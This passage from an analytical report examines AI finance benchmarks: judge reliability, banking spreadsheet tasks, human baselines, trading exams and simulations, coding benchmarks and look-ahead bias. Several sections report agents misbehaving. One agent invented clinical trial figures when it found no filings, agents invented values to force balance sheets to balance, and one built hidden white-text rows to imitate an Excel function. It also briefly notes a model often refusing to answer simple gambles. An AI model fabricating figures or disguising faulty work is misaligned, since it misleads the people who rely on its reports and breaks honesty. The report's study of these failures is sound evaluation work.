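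The findings conflict more seriously on arithmetic. Vals AI reports that scores on financial modelling and on past acquisitions never exceeded 23% in June 2026, which it attributes to the difficulty of combining many steps and carrying numbers through them. Rogo found that the leading models performed almost equally well on calculations once they had the right documents and definitions. Different tools could explain part of the conflict, since BigFinanceBench lets agents write and run Python code, while Finance Agent v2 provides a calculator. Rogo is also comparing models with one another after a correct start, and they could be equally good at the calculations without being reliable. In Finance Agent, one early mistake can also reduce the score for a whole answer to zero if a wrong figure is a dealbreaker.

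Valuation was the strongest category on Hedge-Bench and risk the weakest, yet modelling questions, which are closely related to valuation, were among the hardest on Finance Agent. These results can both hold because the tasks differ. A Hedge-Bench agent argues about what a company is worth using documents already gathered for it, while a Finance Agent question may require the agent to find the inputs itself and calculate a precise value. A model that argues well about valuation could still be unsafe to use for finding the inputs and calculating the value.

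Zhang and colleagues tried to put several benchmarks on one scale of difficulty. Three language models compared pairs of questions and judged which would take an analyst more effort. By this measure, at most 2% of the questions from Finance Agent v2 and BigFinanceBench were hard, compared with a third of those in FrontierFinance (Samaya). Questions with higher ratings generally took human experts longer, which gives the scale some support, but this check used only 27 questions. The models considered how broad a search each question required and how ambiguous it was, so open-ended research questions tend to get higher ratings. A narrow question about an acquisition can be rated moderately difficult even if most agents fail it because the answer depends on one obscure footnote.

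How the tasks were chosen also affects what these scores mean. BigFinanceBench tried its questions on leading AI systems and looked for ones that caused failures. Cho and colleagues chose 102 tasks from more than 5,000, partly for their difficulty. The best finance score on PRBench's hard subset was 0.39, but that subset is the half of the finance tasks on which the tested models did worst. A model that scores 58.8% on such a set would probably do better on a random sample of ordinary questions. The score also doesn't measure how much of an analyst's job the model can do.

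### Checking the model judge

Every benchmark in this group uses at least one model judge. Cho and colleagues use Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether an answer makes each point, though they describe their grading as deterministic. Researchers validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same responses.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of criteria on which two markers give the same verdict. It can be misleading when most verdicts are the same. If an expert marks 80% of criteria as met, a judge that approves everything will agree with the expert 80% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

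κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose an expert and a judge each mark 80% of criteria as met and agree on 90% of them. By chance, both would say "met" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "not met" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the expected chance agreement, pₑ, is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. If each had marked half the criteria as met, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Kappa is 0 for a judge that marks every criterion as met.

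Akyürek and colleagues compared several judges with two experts on 101 tasks. GPT-4.1's average kappa with the experts was 0.605, and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. If half the criteria were met, these values would mean raw agreement of about 80% and 79%. The comparison also used macro F1, which treats one marker's verdicts as correct and averages how well the other identifies met and unmet criteria. By this measure, the experts agreed with each other slightly more (0.813) than GPT-4.1 agreed with them (0.802). On this evidence, GPT-4.1 applies these rubrics about as well as a second expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less reliable, with a kappa of 0.535.

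The experts' own kappa is fairly low for criteria that were supposed to be objective, so human marking would not remove much of the noise. Using several judges can reduce random errors, and Zhang and colleagues take the majority vote of three models. They chose these three partly because the results closely matched those from a committee of nine language models. That supports using a smaller jury, but all nine models could share the same mistakes.

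Small errors by a judge matter most under all-or-nothing marking. Suppose a judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each criterion that a response meets. A perfect response marked on five criteria would pass about 90% of the time. With 52 criteria, roughly the average in FrontierFinance (Samaya), it would pass only about 35% of the time. With partial credit, its average score would be 98% in both cases.

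### When the rubric is wrong or incomplete

A judge that matches the experts perfectly can still give inaccurate marks if the criteria are flawed, because both only decide whether a response meets the criteria. The criteria therefore need separate checking. Akyürek and colleagues had an independent expert review the rubrics, and report 93.9% agreement that the criteria were valid. This is good evidence that mistakes in the criteria are not widespread, but weaker evidence that the rubrics cover everything important, since a reviewer who approves each criterion may not notice what is missing.

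FrontierFinance (Samaya) has a question that compares Booking, Expedia, Airbnb and "other top" online travel agencies. One of its essential criteria requires the response to name Trip.com and MakeMyTrip as the others because each was worth more than $10 billion, a threshold the question doesn't mention. An analyst who reasonably chose different companies would lose credit there and on every later criterion about those two firms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts can give different but equally valid answers, but they argue that such effects average out over many questions. Averaging could plausibly cancel out random differences in taste, but it would not correct a consistent preference for one style of analysis.

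On Hedge-Bench, a Claude model's answer about Iridium went beyond the rubric, which only required it to recognise that the company's radio band works well in bad weather. The answer also included an argument that regulators reserve the band because of this property, which in turn keeps competitors out. Human evaluators considered insights of this kind new and worth investigating, but the insights earned no extra credit. Cho and colleagues warn that a different pair of analysts could have produced a different rubric. A language model generated each rubric in a single pass, and the rubrics may differ from what the analysts said.

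In one of Vals AI's published examples, the rubric may be wrong. The question is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. US insurers owe rebates if they spend less than a set share of their premiums on medical care. According to the rubric, Centene owed nothing in either year. The model answered that Centene was above the threshold as a whole company, but that the rules apply to individual states and plans. It cited $87.5 million in rebates that a Centene subsidiary had to pay in Missouri in 2025. The response failed both criteria about rebates and scored 60.

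The question's author may have intended only the company-wide calculation, but the question does not say so. If the model's description of the Missouri payment is correct, a judge that correctly applies this rubric marks down the more accurate answer, and so would a second expert using it. Researchers could detect this by asking analysts to choose between complete responses without seeing any rubric, then checking whether the preferred responses also scored higher.

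## Banking deliverables compared with human work

Junior investment bankers mostly produce spreadsheets that value a company or a deal, slide decks for clients, and memos. A colleague has to be able to change the purchase price in a spreadsheet and see the figures that depend on it update, so a spreadsheet can be useless even if its numbers are correct. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 100 assignments of this kind. In one, the agent builds an Excel model of a merger between Raytheon and General Dynamics, with drop-down menus for the tax treatment and for General Dynamics' existing debt.

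### How BankerToolBench works

Handshake AI, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, built BankerToolBench with 502 current and former investment bankers. Most of them only answered questions about their work, in surveys of 193 and 129 bankers and interviews with eight more, which Handshake AI used to establish which assignments are common and valuable. Another 172 bankers wrote, completed and reviewed the tasks. Only 21 bankers rated how close the agents' files were to being usable, giving 172 ratings in total, so The Decoder's headline, *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*, greatly overstates the number of reviewers.

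Each task is based on work its author had done at a bank. The author repeated the work with the tools available to the agents, which include company filings, market data and supplied documents, then compared the result with an AI-made version and wrote a rubric. A second banker revised the task with the author, and two more had to approve it. Bankers took five hours on average to complete a task, and up to 21 hours. About a third of the tasks require a spreadsheet, a slide deck and a PDF that are consistent with one another.

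A rubric has about 150 criteria on average, with weights from 1 to 10. One criterion with the top weight is that the balance sheet balances. The task score is the weight of the criteria met, as a percentage of the total weight. GPT-5.4, the best of nine models, averaged 58.1. The choice of harness made little difference for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored between 52.9 and 53.2 in three harnesses.

An agent called Gandalf, which runs on Gemini 3 Flash, marks the work and can inspect a workbook's formulas as well as its displayed values. Lau and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of two bankers on 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks, with a third banker settling the pair's disagreements. Gandalf matched the settled verdicts 88.2% of the time, while the two bankers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time. It is fairer to compare Gandalf's rate with how often each banker matched the settled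 verdicts, which was 90.9% for one and 85.8% for the other. Gandalf falls between them, even though the bankers' own verdicts helped determine the settled ones.

Gandalf tends to be more lenient than the bankers. Of the criteria that the bankers failed, it passed 18.6% overall and 39.6% of those about following instructions. The published error rates imply that it marked about 62% of all criteria as met, compared with 58% for the bankers.

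### What counts as a pass

Lau and colleagues calculated the pass rate using a cut-off score of 80. The 21 bankers rated how close each file was to something they would send to a senior colleague, from 1 (unusable) to 5 (sendable as it is). The researchers counted a 4 or 5 as acceptable and chose 80 because it best separated acceptable files from the rest.

GPT-5.4 passed an average of 16% of tasks per run across three runs. It passed 13% of tasks in all three runs and 23% in at least one. Most of the tasks it passed in a typical run were therefore ones it passed every time, and extra attempts added few others.

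A file that passes may still be unacceptable to a banker. Files above the cut-off were 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as files below it, but the bankers rated only 13% of all the files acceptable. If one file in eight was above the cut-off, which is midway between the pass rates of the two models whose files they rated, the bankers would have accepted about a third of the files above it and a tenth of those below. The score is an imperfect guide partly because bankers disagree with each other. A file that one banker found acceptable was only 3.68 times as likely to be acceptable to a second banker, so the score predicts a banker's rating almost as well as another banker's rating does.

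A stricter measure counts only files that meet every criterion with the top weight. GPT-5.4 managed this on 2% of tasks.

### Useful drafts and finished work

The bankers rated files from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Verdict | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Sendable as it is | 0% |
| Needs light edits | 13% |
| Needs moderate edits | 19% |
| Needs major rework | 41% |
| Unusable | 27% |

None of the files was ready to send, but in 69% of cases the banker would have worked from the AI's output instead of starting from scratch. Both findings can be true because a file that falls short of finished work can still be a better starting point than an empty spreadsheet.

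Only 32% of the ratings were for moderate edits or better. In at least 37% of the ratings, therefore, bankers would have kept a file they rated as unusable or in need of major rework, which the scale describes as "core logic issues but salvageable". The company data and layout in such a file could still save time. However, Lau and colleagues did not time bankers repairing the drafts, so the 69% reflects what the bankers expected to do, not hours saved.

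A draft can also look good but need work that isn't obvious at first. Claude Opus 4.6 hard-coded most of the key values in its spreadsheets, entering numbers where a banker would use formulas. GPT-5.4 did the same in a model of Datadog buying PagerDuty. It calculated the earnings in a Python script and copied the results into Excel, so changing the purchase price had no effect. That file scored 22. In another task, GPT-5.4 found no filings for a drug company and invented clinical trial figures.

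Bankers can miss these faults. In a separate exercise, bankers compared pairs of AI-made files without knowing which model produced each one. Many later acknowledged that they had overlooked important checks, such as whether key values were formulas.

The 0% may also be too harsh. The bankers knew they were rating AI output, because one of the questions mentioned it, and they rated no human-made files for comparison. Bankers normally revise their work through several rounds of feedback, so a junior analyst's first draft might rarely be ready to send either. Handshake AI has a commercial interest in finding that models need more expert training, although it has published the tasks, rubrics and grader for others to check.

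### Comparing pass rates on 100 tasks

GPT-5.4 passed 16% of 100 tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 10%. The standard error formula for independent tasks gives GPT-5.4's pass rate a 95% interval of about 9% to 23%. If the two results were separate samples, the 95% interval for the six-point gap would run from about −3 to 15 points, so the gap is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 is better.

Both models attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could provide stronger evidence. Suppose that in one run GPT-5.4 passed 16 tasks and Gemini passed 10. If GPT-5.4 passed every task that Gemini passed, the models differed on only six tasks, all in GPT-5.4's favor. Two equally good models would produce such a one-sided split about 3% of the time. If the models had no passes in common, they differed on 26 tasks, of which GPT-5.4 passed 16. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven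 about a third of the time.

Lau and colleagues publish this kind of comparison for scores. GPT-5.4 averaged only two points more than GPT-5.2 but scored higher on 70% of tasks, which would be very unlikely if the models were equally good. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on 54% of tasks, which could easily be chance.

### People and agents on the same modelling tasks

BankerToolBench compares models only with one another, so it does not show how far a score of 58.1 is from a competent banker's. FrontierFinance (computer use), from Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), also compares them with people. Its 25 tasks involve building complete financial models from public information. Some require valuing a company by its expected future cash flows, and others require calculating the return from a leveraged buyout, in which an investor buys a company largely with borrowed money.

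Experts marked the work of people and two agents on ten of the 25 tasks. Marking took more than two and a half hours per task on average.

| | Average score | Hours per task | Files needing a rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.2% | 18.3 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 0.97 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 0.71 | 6 of 10 |

A file needed a rebuild if starting again would be more efficient than revising it.

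Krumdick and colleagues conclude that the experts outperformed both agents. The evidence is strong for Claude Opus 4.6, where the ten paired differences give a 95% interval of about 5 to 26 points in the experts' favour. It is much weaker for GPT-5.4, which beat the human on three tasks and lost by 28 points on one, a financial model of the cloud company Rackspace. The interval for GPT-5.4 is about −2 to 14 points in the experts' favour, so another ten tasks could reverse the order.

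People and agents also made different mistakes. The experts' spreadsheets generally worked, but some of their forecasts were simplistic, such as those that assumed a constant growth rate without explanation. The agents were good at gathering information but often built faulty spreadsheets. They linked forecasts to the wrong periods and invented values to make balance sheets balance. One agent built about 88 hidden rows, with labels missing or in white text, to imitate a table that Excel can produce with a built-in function.

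Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged all 25 tasks against the same rubrics, and Krumdick and colleagues found that it consistently overrated the agents. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 83.0%, both higher than the experts' marks for human work on the ten tasks. Its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the experts' marks, up from 0.20 without the detailed rubrics. Other judges of spreadsheets may therefore not agree with experts as closely as Gandalf does with bankers.

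### What a human baseline has to control

A human baseline is the result people achieve on the same tasks under known conditions. Those conditions can change the comparison as much as the choice of model does.

Experience affects both the score and the hours. FrontierFinance (computer use) estimated that models forecasting a company's income, balance sheet and cash flow together would take 13 to 16 hours, but the experts spent 35 hours on each of the two that were marked. Two models for lenders took 6.5 and 7.5 hours, less than the estimated 10 to 12. Someone who builds the same kind of model every week might be much faster, which would reduce the agents' speed advantage.

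The agents' hours should also include checking and repairs. GPT-5.4 was about 19 times as fast as the experts, but its hour of work becomes 3.5 hours once 2.5 hours of checking are added. Rebuilding two files in ten would add an average of 3.7 hours per task if each rebuild took the usual 18.3 hours. GPT-5.4 would still save time if repairing each of the other files took less than about 14 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, with six rebuilds in ten, the total reaches 14 hours before anyone repairs the remaining files, so most of the saving is gone. These estimates leave out the time needed to check a person's work. Including it would make the agents look somewhat better.

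A fair comparison also requires people and agents to have comparable tools. Bankers often have their firm's templates and past deals to work from, while the agents in BankerToolBench had neither. A bank whose staff already use AI would learn more from a baseline in which people could use it. Provider filters can also affect a result. Danial A.'s *Introducing IB-bench* reports a score of 9.2% for GPT-5.2 on 33 banking tasks, but the provider's filters blocked 11 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.5% on that test, although GPT-5.2 scored higher than it did on BankerToolBench.

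Graders should not know whether a person or an agent made a file, as in METR's study of software fixes. Hiding this is harder with spreadsheets, because unusual formatting or hard-coded values can reveal that an agent made the file.

One person's work may also be a poor standard for tasks that involve judgement. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) graded financial models that different professional analysts had built for the same company against one another, and the median score was only 0.33. An agent that scored 0.33 against a single analyst might therefore be doing as well as another professional. The paper's benchmark separates fixed checks from questions of judgement, and it found agents far better at building financial models than at working out the assumptions behind a valuation.

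Krumdick and colleagues observed almost the reverse, since their agents struggled most with construction. The two tests may define good construction differently, or the agents may have improved between April and July 2026.

### Correct formulas and wrong numbers

Agents' spreadsheets from later in 2026 were mostly well constructed, according to Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026). The benchmark has 103 tasks written by finance experts, each expected to take a person at least five hours, and the leaderboard uses 51 hidden ones. Agents attempt each task in two ways. In one, they fill in a workbook from which an expert has removed the values and formulas, and Vals AI counts the cells that match the original. In the other, they build a workbook from scratch, and an AI model grades it against a rubric.

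Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest overall score in October 2026, at 76.67%. In the workbooks it built from scratch, it passed 89% of the formula checks and 81% of the presentation checks, but only 64% of the numerical checks. A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even if one of those cells contains a wrong number. For example, if an agent enters a company's debt as $90 million instead of $900 million, the interest formula can be correct while the interest is far too low. The error carries through to profit and the value of the company.

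This helps explain why agents did worst on buyouts and cash-flow valuations, which are long chains of calculations. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70% on each, compared with 87% on summaries of company data, where an error usually affects fewer figures.

Partial credit makes such work look closer to finished than it is. Vals AI says high scores indicate "substantial but incomplete work" and warns that the files are not ready for clients. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), another spreadsheet benchmark, found that agents' scores were much closer together than their pass rates, because even failed attempts met many of the criteria for structure and format. The agents failed most tasks even though the benchmark's judge was more likely to miss a mistake than to report a false one.

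### Results for late 2026

Newer models have replaced those that Lau and colleagues tested, and they would probably pass more than 16% of BankerToolBench tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed 10% of those tasks, scored 52.62% on the Excel Modeling Benchmark, 24 points below Claude Fable 5.1. That gap gives a rough idea of the progress since then, but we can't tell from spreadsheet scores how many more BankerToolBench tasks newer models would pass.

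In version 1.1 of the Excel Modeling Benchmark, which has a newer model judge, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 77.4%. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), updated on 25 November, lists Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon at 76.5% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 76.0%. The benchmark has only 51 tasks, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. GPT-6.2 Astra came 27th on Finance Agent v2.1, which tests financial research, so that score would have been a poor predictor of how well it builds spreadsheets.

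Pass rates are much higher on APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor that includes investment banking tasks. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* lists Gemini 3.7 Flash first, with a single-attempt pass rate of 71.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 second, with 69.3%. These models are newer than GPT-5.4, and the tasks are also much smaller. According to Lau and colleagues, the banking tasks take people an average of 1.4 hours, and only 17% require the agent to produce a file.

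## Trading-firm exams and market simulations

A trader who quotes a wrong price can lose money within seconds, so trading firms test whether their staff can reason about prices and act on their conclusions. Some firms have given AI models similar tests.

Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 listed four kinds of question in IMC's evaluations. IMC has not published any examples, but all four are familiar from trading work. Factual lookup might mean finding how many options a desk held at noon. A conceptual question might be why an option usually becomes more valuable when the price of the underlying share swings more widely. Root-cause analysis means finding out why something happened, such as why a desk lost money on a day when its forecast was right. An expected-value question is whether a trade is worth making, given the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

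### Fair value, expected value and adverse selection

IMC is a market maker. It offers to buy a security at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and hopes to earn the difference, called the spread. To set these prices, it estimates the security's fair value, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a share will be worth either $90 or $110 tomorrow, with equal probability. Its fair value is $100, and a market maker offers to buy at $98 and sell at $102. If someone buys at $102, the market maker will gain $12 should the share fall to $90 and lose $8 should it rise to $110. The expected value of the sale is the average of these results, a profit of $2.

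Now suppose that 30% of customers already know tomorrow's value, while the rest buy or sell at random. The informed customers buy only when the share is going to $110, so the market maker always loses $8 on them. The expected value of a sale becomes

0.7 × $2 − 0.3 × $8 = −$1

and the quote that looked profitable loses money. This is adverse selection: the customers who accept a price include those who know it is wrong. To break even, the market maker would have to charge $103. If the share could be worth $80 or $120 instead, it would have to charge $106. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) likewise found in simulations that adverse selection costs market makers most when prices are far from the true value.

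Each order also carries information. After one customer buys, the chance that the share is going to $110 rises from 50% to 65%, and its fair value rises to $103. A second purchase raises the fair value to about $105.50. A market maker that charges $104 after the first purchase therefore loses about $1.50, on average, when the second customer buys.

### Optiver's exam and simulation

Optiver's *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)*, undated but online by 29 May 2026, describes how the market-making firm tested language models on trading. Quintin Brown, a trader on its AI team, first gave them Optiver's intern exam, on which the median intern scored 61%. The models' names and scores appear only in the article's charts, but the text describes their performance as broadly comparable to the interns' in many areas. Most of the models' errors came in harder cases, such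 as setting prices around an election or answering questions about how markets are organised.

The models also did well in games that teach interns to make markets. They could calculate fair value, recognise when a counterparty might have more information, and explain how to adjust their prices.

The models did worse in a simulation designed for traders with six months on the job. Newer models beat older ones but fell short of Optiver's traders. After correctly adjusting their price to new information and trading on it, models repeatedly failed to adjust again when more information arrived, as in the second purchase in the example above. They also struggled to think more than one or two steps ahead and made optimistic assumptions about how other traders would respond.

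Expected value was among the models' weakest areas, although they could explain the principle. They often traded less than the optimal amount, or hedged (made an offsetting trade to reduce risk) when a profitable opportunity was available. They also sometimes identified an informed counterparty and still traded at a price with negative expected value. Telling them to take more risk would not fix both problems, since it could encourage these losing trades.

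Trading small isn't always a mistake, because a trader who stakes everything on each favourable bet will eventually go bankrupt. The Kelly criterion gives the share of capital to stake for the fastest long-run growth:

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per dollar staked. For a bet with a 60% chance of winning $1 per dollar staked, the optimal stake is 20% of capital. Staking 10% gives about three quarters of the maximum growth rate, while staking 40% slowly shrinks the capital over time. A trader who is unsure of p has good reason to stake less. Optiver does not explain how it calculated the optimal size, so the trades with negative expected value are clearer evidence of poor decisions than the small trades.

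The article also gives no count of the errors and does not describe the harness. A model that can save its latest estimate in a file might update it more reliably than one that has to find it in a long conversation.

### Other evidence of a gap between knowledge and action

Other researchers have found similar failures. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to increase a bankroll by betting on a simulated season of English Premier League football, using bookmakers' real odds. Every model lost money on average over five runs. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and only 3 of 25 runs ended in profit.

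The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% makes it hard for anyone to profit. However, the agents only had to place one bet of at least a penny per matchday. Betting the minimum would have lost at most £1.20 of a £220 bankroll over 120 matchdays, so on average every model did worse than it would have with minimum bets. The harness doesn't seem to be the main reason for the losses. Neither moving Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Code nor giving it research papers on betting improved its results.

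Negotiations and auctions are closer parallels to adverse selection. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that frontier models accept deals that leave them worse off and fail to walk away when no deal can benefit both sides. In an auction for something worth the same to everyone, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated its value. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found that winning models lost an average of 2.54 units against three rivals and 5.55 against six. In experiments, people overpay in these auctions too.

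The investment firm Elm Wealth runs a game in which players see the next day's headlines and trade $1 million in stocks and bonds. Moontower's *AI Traders*, a newsletter by an options trader, relays the finding that models read the news well but struggled to decide how much to bet. Claude still won 65% of its contests against human players, while ChatGPT won half, and Grok and Gemini won fewer than half. The human players were members of the public, who are probably easier to beat than Optiver's traders.

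Models can act on a gap between price and value in some settings. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), simulated prices stayed closer to fair value when Claude or Gemini models replaced traders who placed random orders. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of model traders converged on the expected price less well than markets of people. These findings are compatible because trading better than chance is much easier than trading as well as people do.

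Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied the gap more directly using simple maps described in text. They asked agents about their situation and estimated the agents' beliefs from the models' internal activity. These answers and estimates were often more reliable than the agents' behaviour, so some failures probably occurred because the agents did not act on what they knew. Navigating a map is very different from trading, but the result makes Optiver's description more plausible.

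### IMC's claim about Fable 5

IMC reported that Fable 5 aced its evaluations, including expected-value analysis, where Optiver had found models weak. IMC was probably testing a newer model than Optiver had, because Optiver's article was online before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Optiver also found that newer models did better than older ones.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that newer models rely more on expected value. The researchers offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. A model that maximizes expected value should switch to the sure amount at around 10. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, giving up expected value for certainty. GPT-5.6 switched at 9.49, which the researchers count as neutral towards risk.

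Claude models did not follow this trend. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than other leading models, and Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose. Opus 5's switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time. The study's nine main models did not include Fable 5, so these results are only weak evidence of how it would behave. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to simple gambles may not predict how a model acts as an agent.

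The difference could come from the format of the tests rather than from better models. A written question might give the prices and the 30% chance of an informed buyer, then ask whether to sell at $102. A model could answer correctly every time and still miss the second purchase in a simulation. The models Optiver tested did well on theory and calculation, so they might have done well on such questions. IMC's four categories sound more like written analysis than live decisions, but the announcement lists them after the word "including", so the evaluations may have covered more.

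The two firms may also have used different standards. Optiver compared the models with interns and traders, but the announcement includes no pass mark or human score for IMC's tests. "Aced" could mean that Fable 5 matched experienced traders or that it answered nearly all of a set of easier questions.

The published information establishes only the order of events, not whether Fable 5 would trade better than the models in Optiver's simulation, because neither firm has published a result for Fable 5 on a test whose tasks and human scores are known. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* promotes the successor model's reasoning in quantitative finance, but its benchmark table contains no trading test. IMC's statement is still useful evidence that a trading firm found Fable 5 strong at analysis. A firm that wants a model to choose its own trades would need to test that ability separately.

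### Trading code that runs but gives wrong numbers

Individual trades are also hard to test. Zhang (2026) argues that because prices move continuously but a model must choose between buying, selling and waiting, a tiny change in the input can reverse its decision. If the model instead writes a program for the strategy, the program can apply the same rules every time, and a grader can check its results against those of a correct version.

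*Market-Bench* (Srivastava, Jung and Mateega, 2025) uses this approach. It gave 13 models written descriptions of three trading strategies and asked for programs that replay market data and calculate each strategy's profit and positions. The simplest strategy buys and sells Microsoft shares at set times. Another trades Coca-Cola against Pepsi when the gap between their prices becomes unusually wide. The hardest strategy buys and sells Microsoft shares to offset the risk of a set of options. This benchmark, also spelled *MarketBench*, is unrelated to the *Market-Bench* by Zheng, Duan and colleagues, in which models compete as retailers.

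The programs also have to track the shares that their own orders use up. If a program orders ten shares when only eight are for sale at a given price, it can buy only eight at that price, and its next order cannot buy the same eight again. A program that does not track this will run normally but report profits that were never available.

Each strategy has five rounds with different data and settings. A round counts as executable if any of up to three attempts runs successfully. The researchers then measure accuracy by mean absolute error, the average difference between the program's figures and those of a reference program. If a program's profit is off by $40 and its largest loss by $20, its error is 30.

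| Model | Executable rounds (of 15) | Error, scheduled trades | Error, Coca-Cola and Pepsi | Error, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15 | 14.83 | 52.22 | 4,595.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 1,545.89 | 107.02 | 1,369.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 16.36 | 193.32 | 16,157.31 |
| Qwen3 Max | 15 | 2,015.66 | 408,991,460.86 | 329,700.43 |
| Nova Premier | 2 | 242.34 | 133.10 | 21,345.75 |

Five of the 13 models produced executable code in every round, including Qwen3 Max, whose error on the Coca-Cola and Pepsi strategy was about 409 million. Amazon's Nova Premier never produced working code for that strategy but came fourth. When all of a model's attempts fail, the benchmark assigns it the error of a program that repeats its starting figures throughout. That error averaged 133.10, and only three models did better. GPT-5.1 Codex-Max's code ran in all five rounds but had a slightly larger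 error, 136.97.

The errors are absolute amounts, so they cannot be compared across strategies, and a large error on one strategy can dominate a model's average. The dominant error is on hedging for most models, but on the Coca-Cola and Pepsi strategy for Qwen3 Max. The paper's combined ranking also puts Grok 4 first with an error of 443, although the errors reported for Grok 4 on the three strategies average 638. The results for each strategy are therefore a better guide than the combined ranking.

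Srivastava and colleagues report no results from human programmers given the same descriptions, so some of the differences could come from reasonable readings of an ambiguous instruction. Ambiguity would hardly explain an error of 409 million, though. The models also had to submit each program without running it. A programmer who could run the code would notice a figure that large, but might miss a slightly wrong hedge that produced a believable profit.

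The benchmark's leaderboard, AfterQuery's *Introductory Quantitative Trading*, lists the same 13 models, none of them released in 2026. Coding agents have improved greatly since those models were released and can test their own programs, so current error rates are probably much lower. *Quant-Arena* (2026) tested nine frontier models in October on a broader task. The models had to find trading signals in records of Chinese shares, revise them using limited feedback and submit a final strategy for testing on new data. The main measure is the strategy's return, and a low return could result from either a programming error or a poor trading idea.

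## Backtests and live trading

Profit is an appealing score for a trading agent because it needs no answer key and is what the agent's owner wants. In a backtest, researchers run a strategy on past prices and calculate what it would have earned. In a live test, the agent trades as prices arrive, sometimes with real money.

A trading return reflects skill, luck and the movement of the whole market. Comparing it with an index removes much of the market's effect, but luck can take years to average out.

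### How long a track record has to be

A strategy's excess return is its return minus the risk-free rate, which is the interest on a safe investment such as short-term government debt. Its volatility is the standard deviation of its returns. The Sharpe ratio is the average annual excess return divided by the annual volatility. For example, a strategy that averages 10 percentage points a year above the risk-free rate, with an annual volatility of 10 percentage points, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

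To judge whether an average excess return could be luck, analysts divide it by its standard error, which gives the t-statistic. If μ is the average annual excess return, σ the annual volatility and T the number of years observed, then

t = μ / (σ/√T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

A strategy whose true excess return is zero produces a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time, so 2 is a common threshold. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 takes four years on average to reach it, and one with a ratio of 0.5 takes 16 years. After four years, about half of the strategies with a true ratio of 1 would fall short of the threshold. It would take about eight years for 80% of them to pass.

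Recording returns every minute instead of every day doesn't shorten the wait, because each shorter interval is noisier relative to its average return. A strategy would need a Sharpe ratio of about 10 to reach the threshold in a two-week contest, or about 6 in a six-week one. A backtest avoids the wait by using years of past prices.

### What a model remembers

Look-ahead bias, an old problem, is the error of testing a trading decision with knowledge that was not available when the decision would have been made. For example, a researcher who tests a strategy starting in 2004 on today's largest companies has already excluded companies that have since gone bankrupt.

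Language models can contain knowledge of later events, because their training data often includes both the original news and later articles about how the market reacted. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a share that rose by 318% during one day, with several trading halts. The episode got so much coverage that it was almost certainly in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.3. If a researcher asks that model to predict the share's next move from the previous day's news, it may recall the answer.

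*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of recall with 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a particular day. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 averaged about 85% on the price questions, where answers within 1% earned full credit and answers within 3% earned half credit.

They then measured how much five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, earned before and after the model's training cutoff of October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 shares in the second and third quarters of 2021, when the market rose by 13.8%, and in the third and fourth quarters of 2024, when it rose by 13.4%. Their total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

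Memory is a plausible cause, but this comparison doesn't isolate it. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4, and the five agents' results aren't independent because they share a model and a market. The agents' designers may also have tuned them on older data. Li, Zeng and colleagues found some further support for memory. When they changed the agents' inputs, for instance by removing important news or replacing prices with random ones, 69% to 82% of predictions stayed the same. However, most predictions would also stay the same for an agent that nearly always recommends holding a share.

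### Remedies for look-ahead bias

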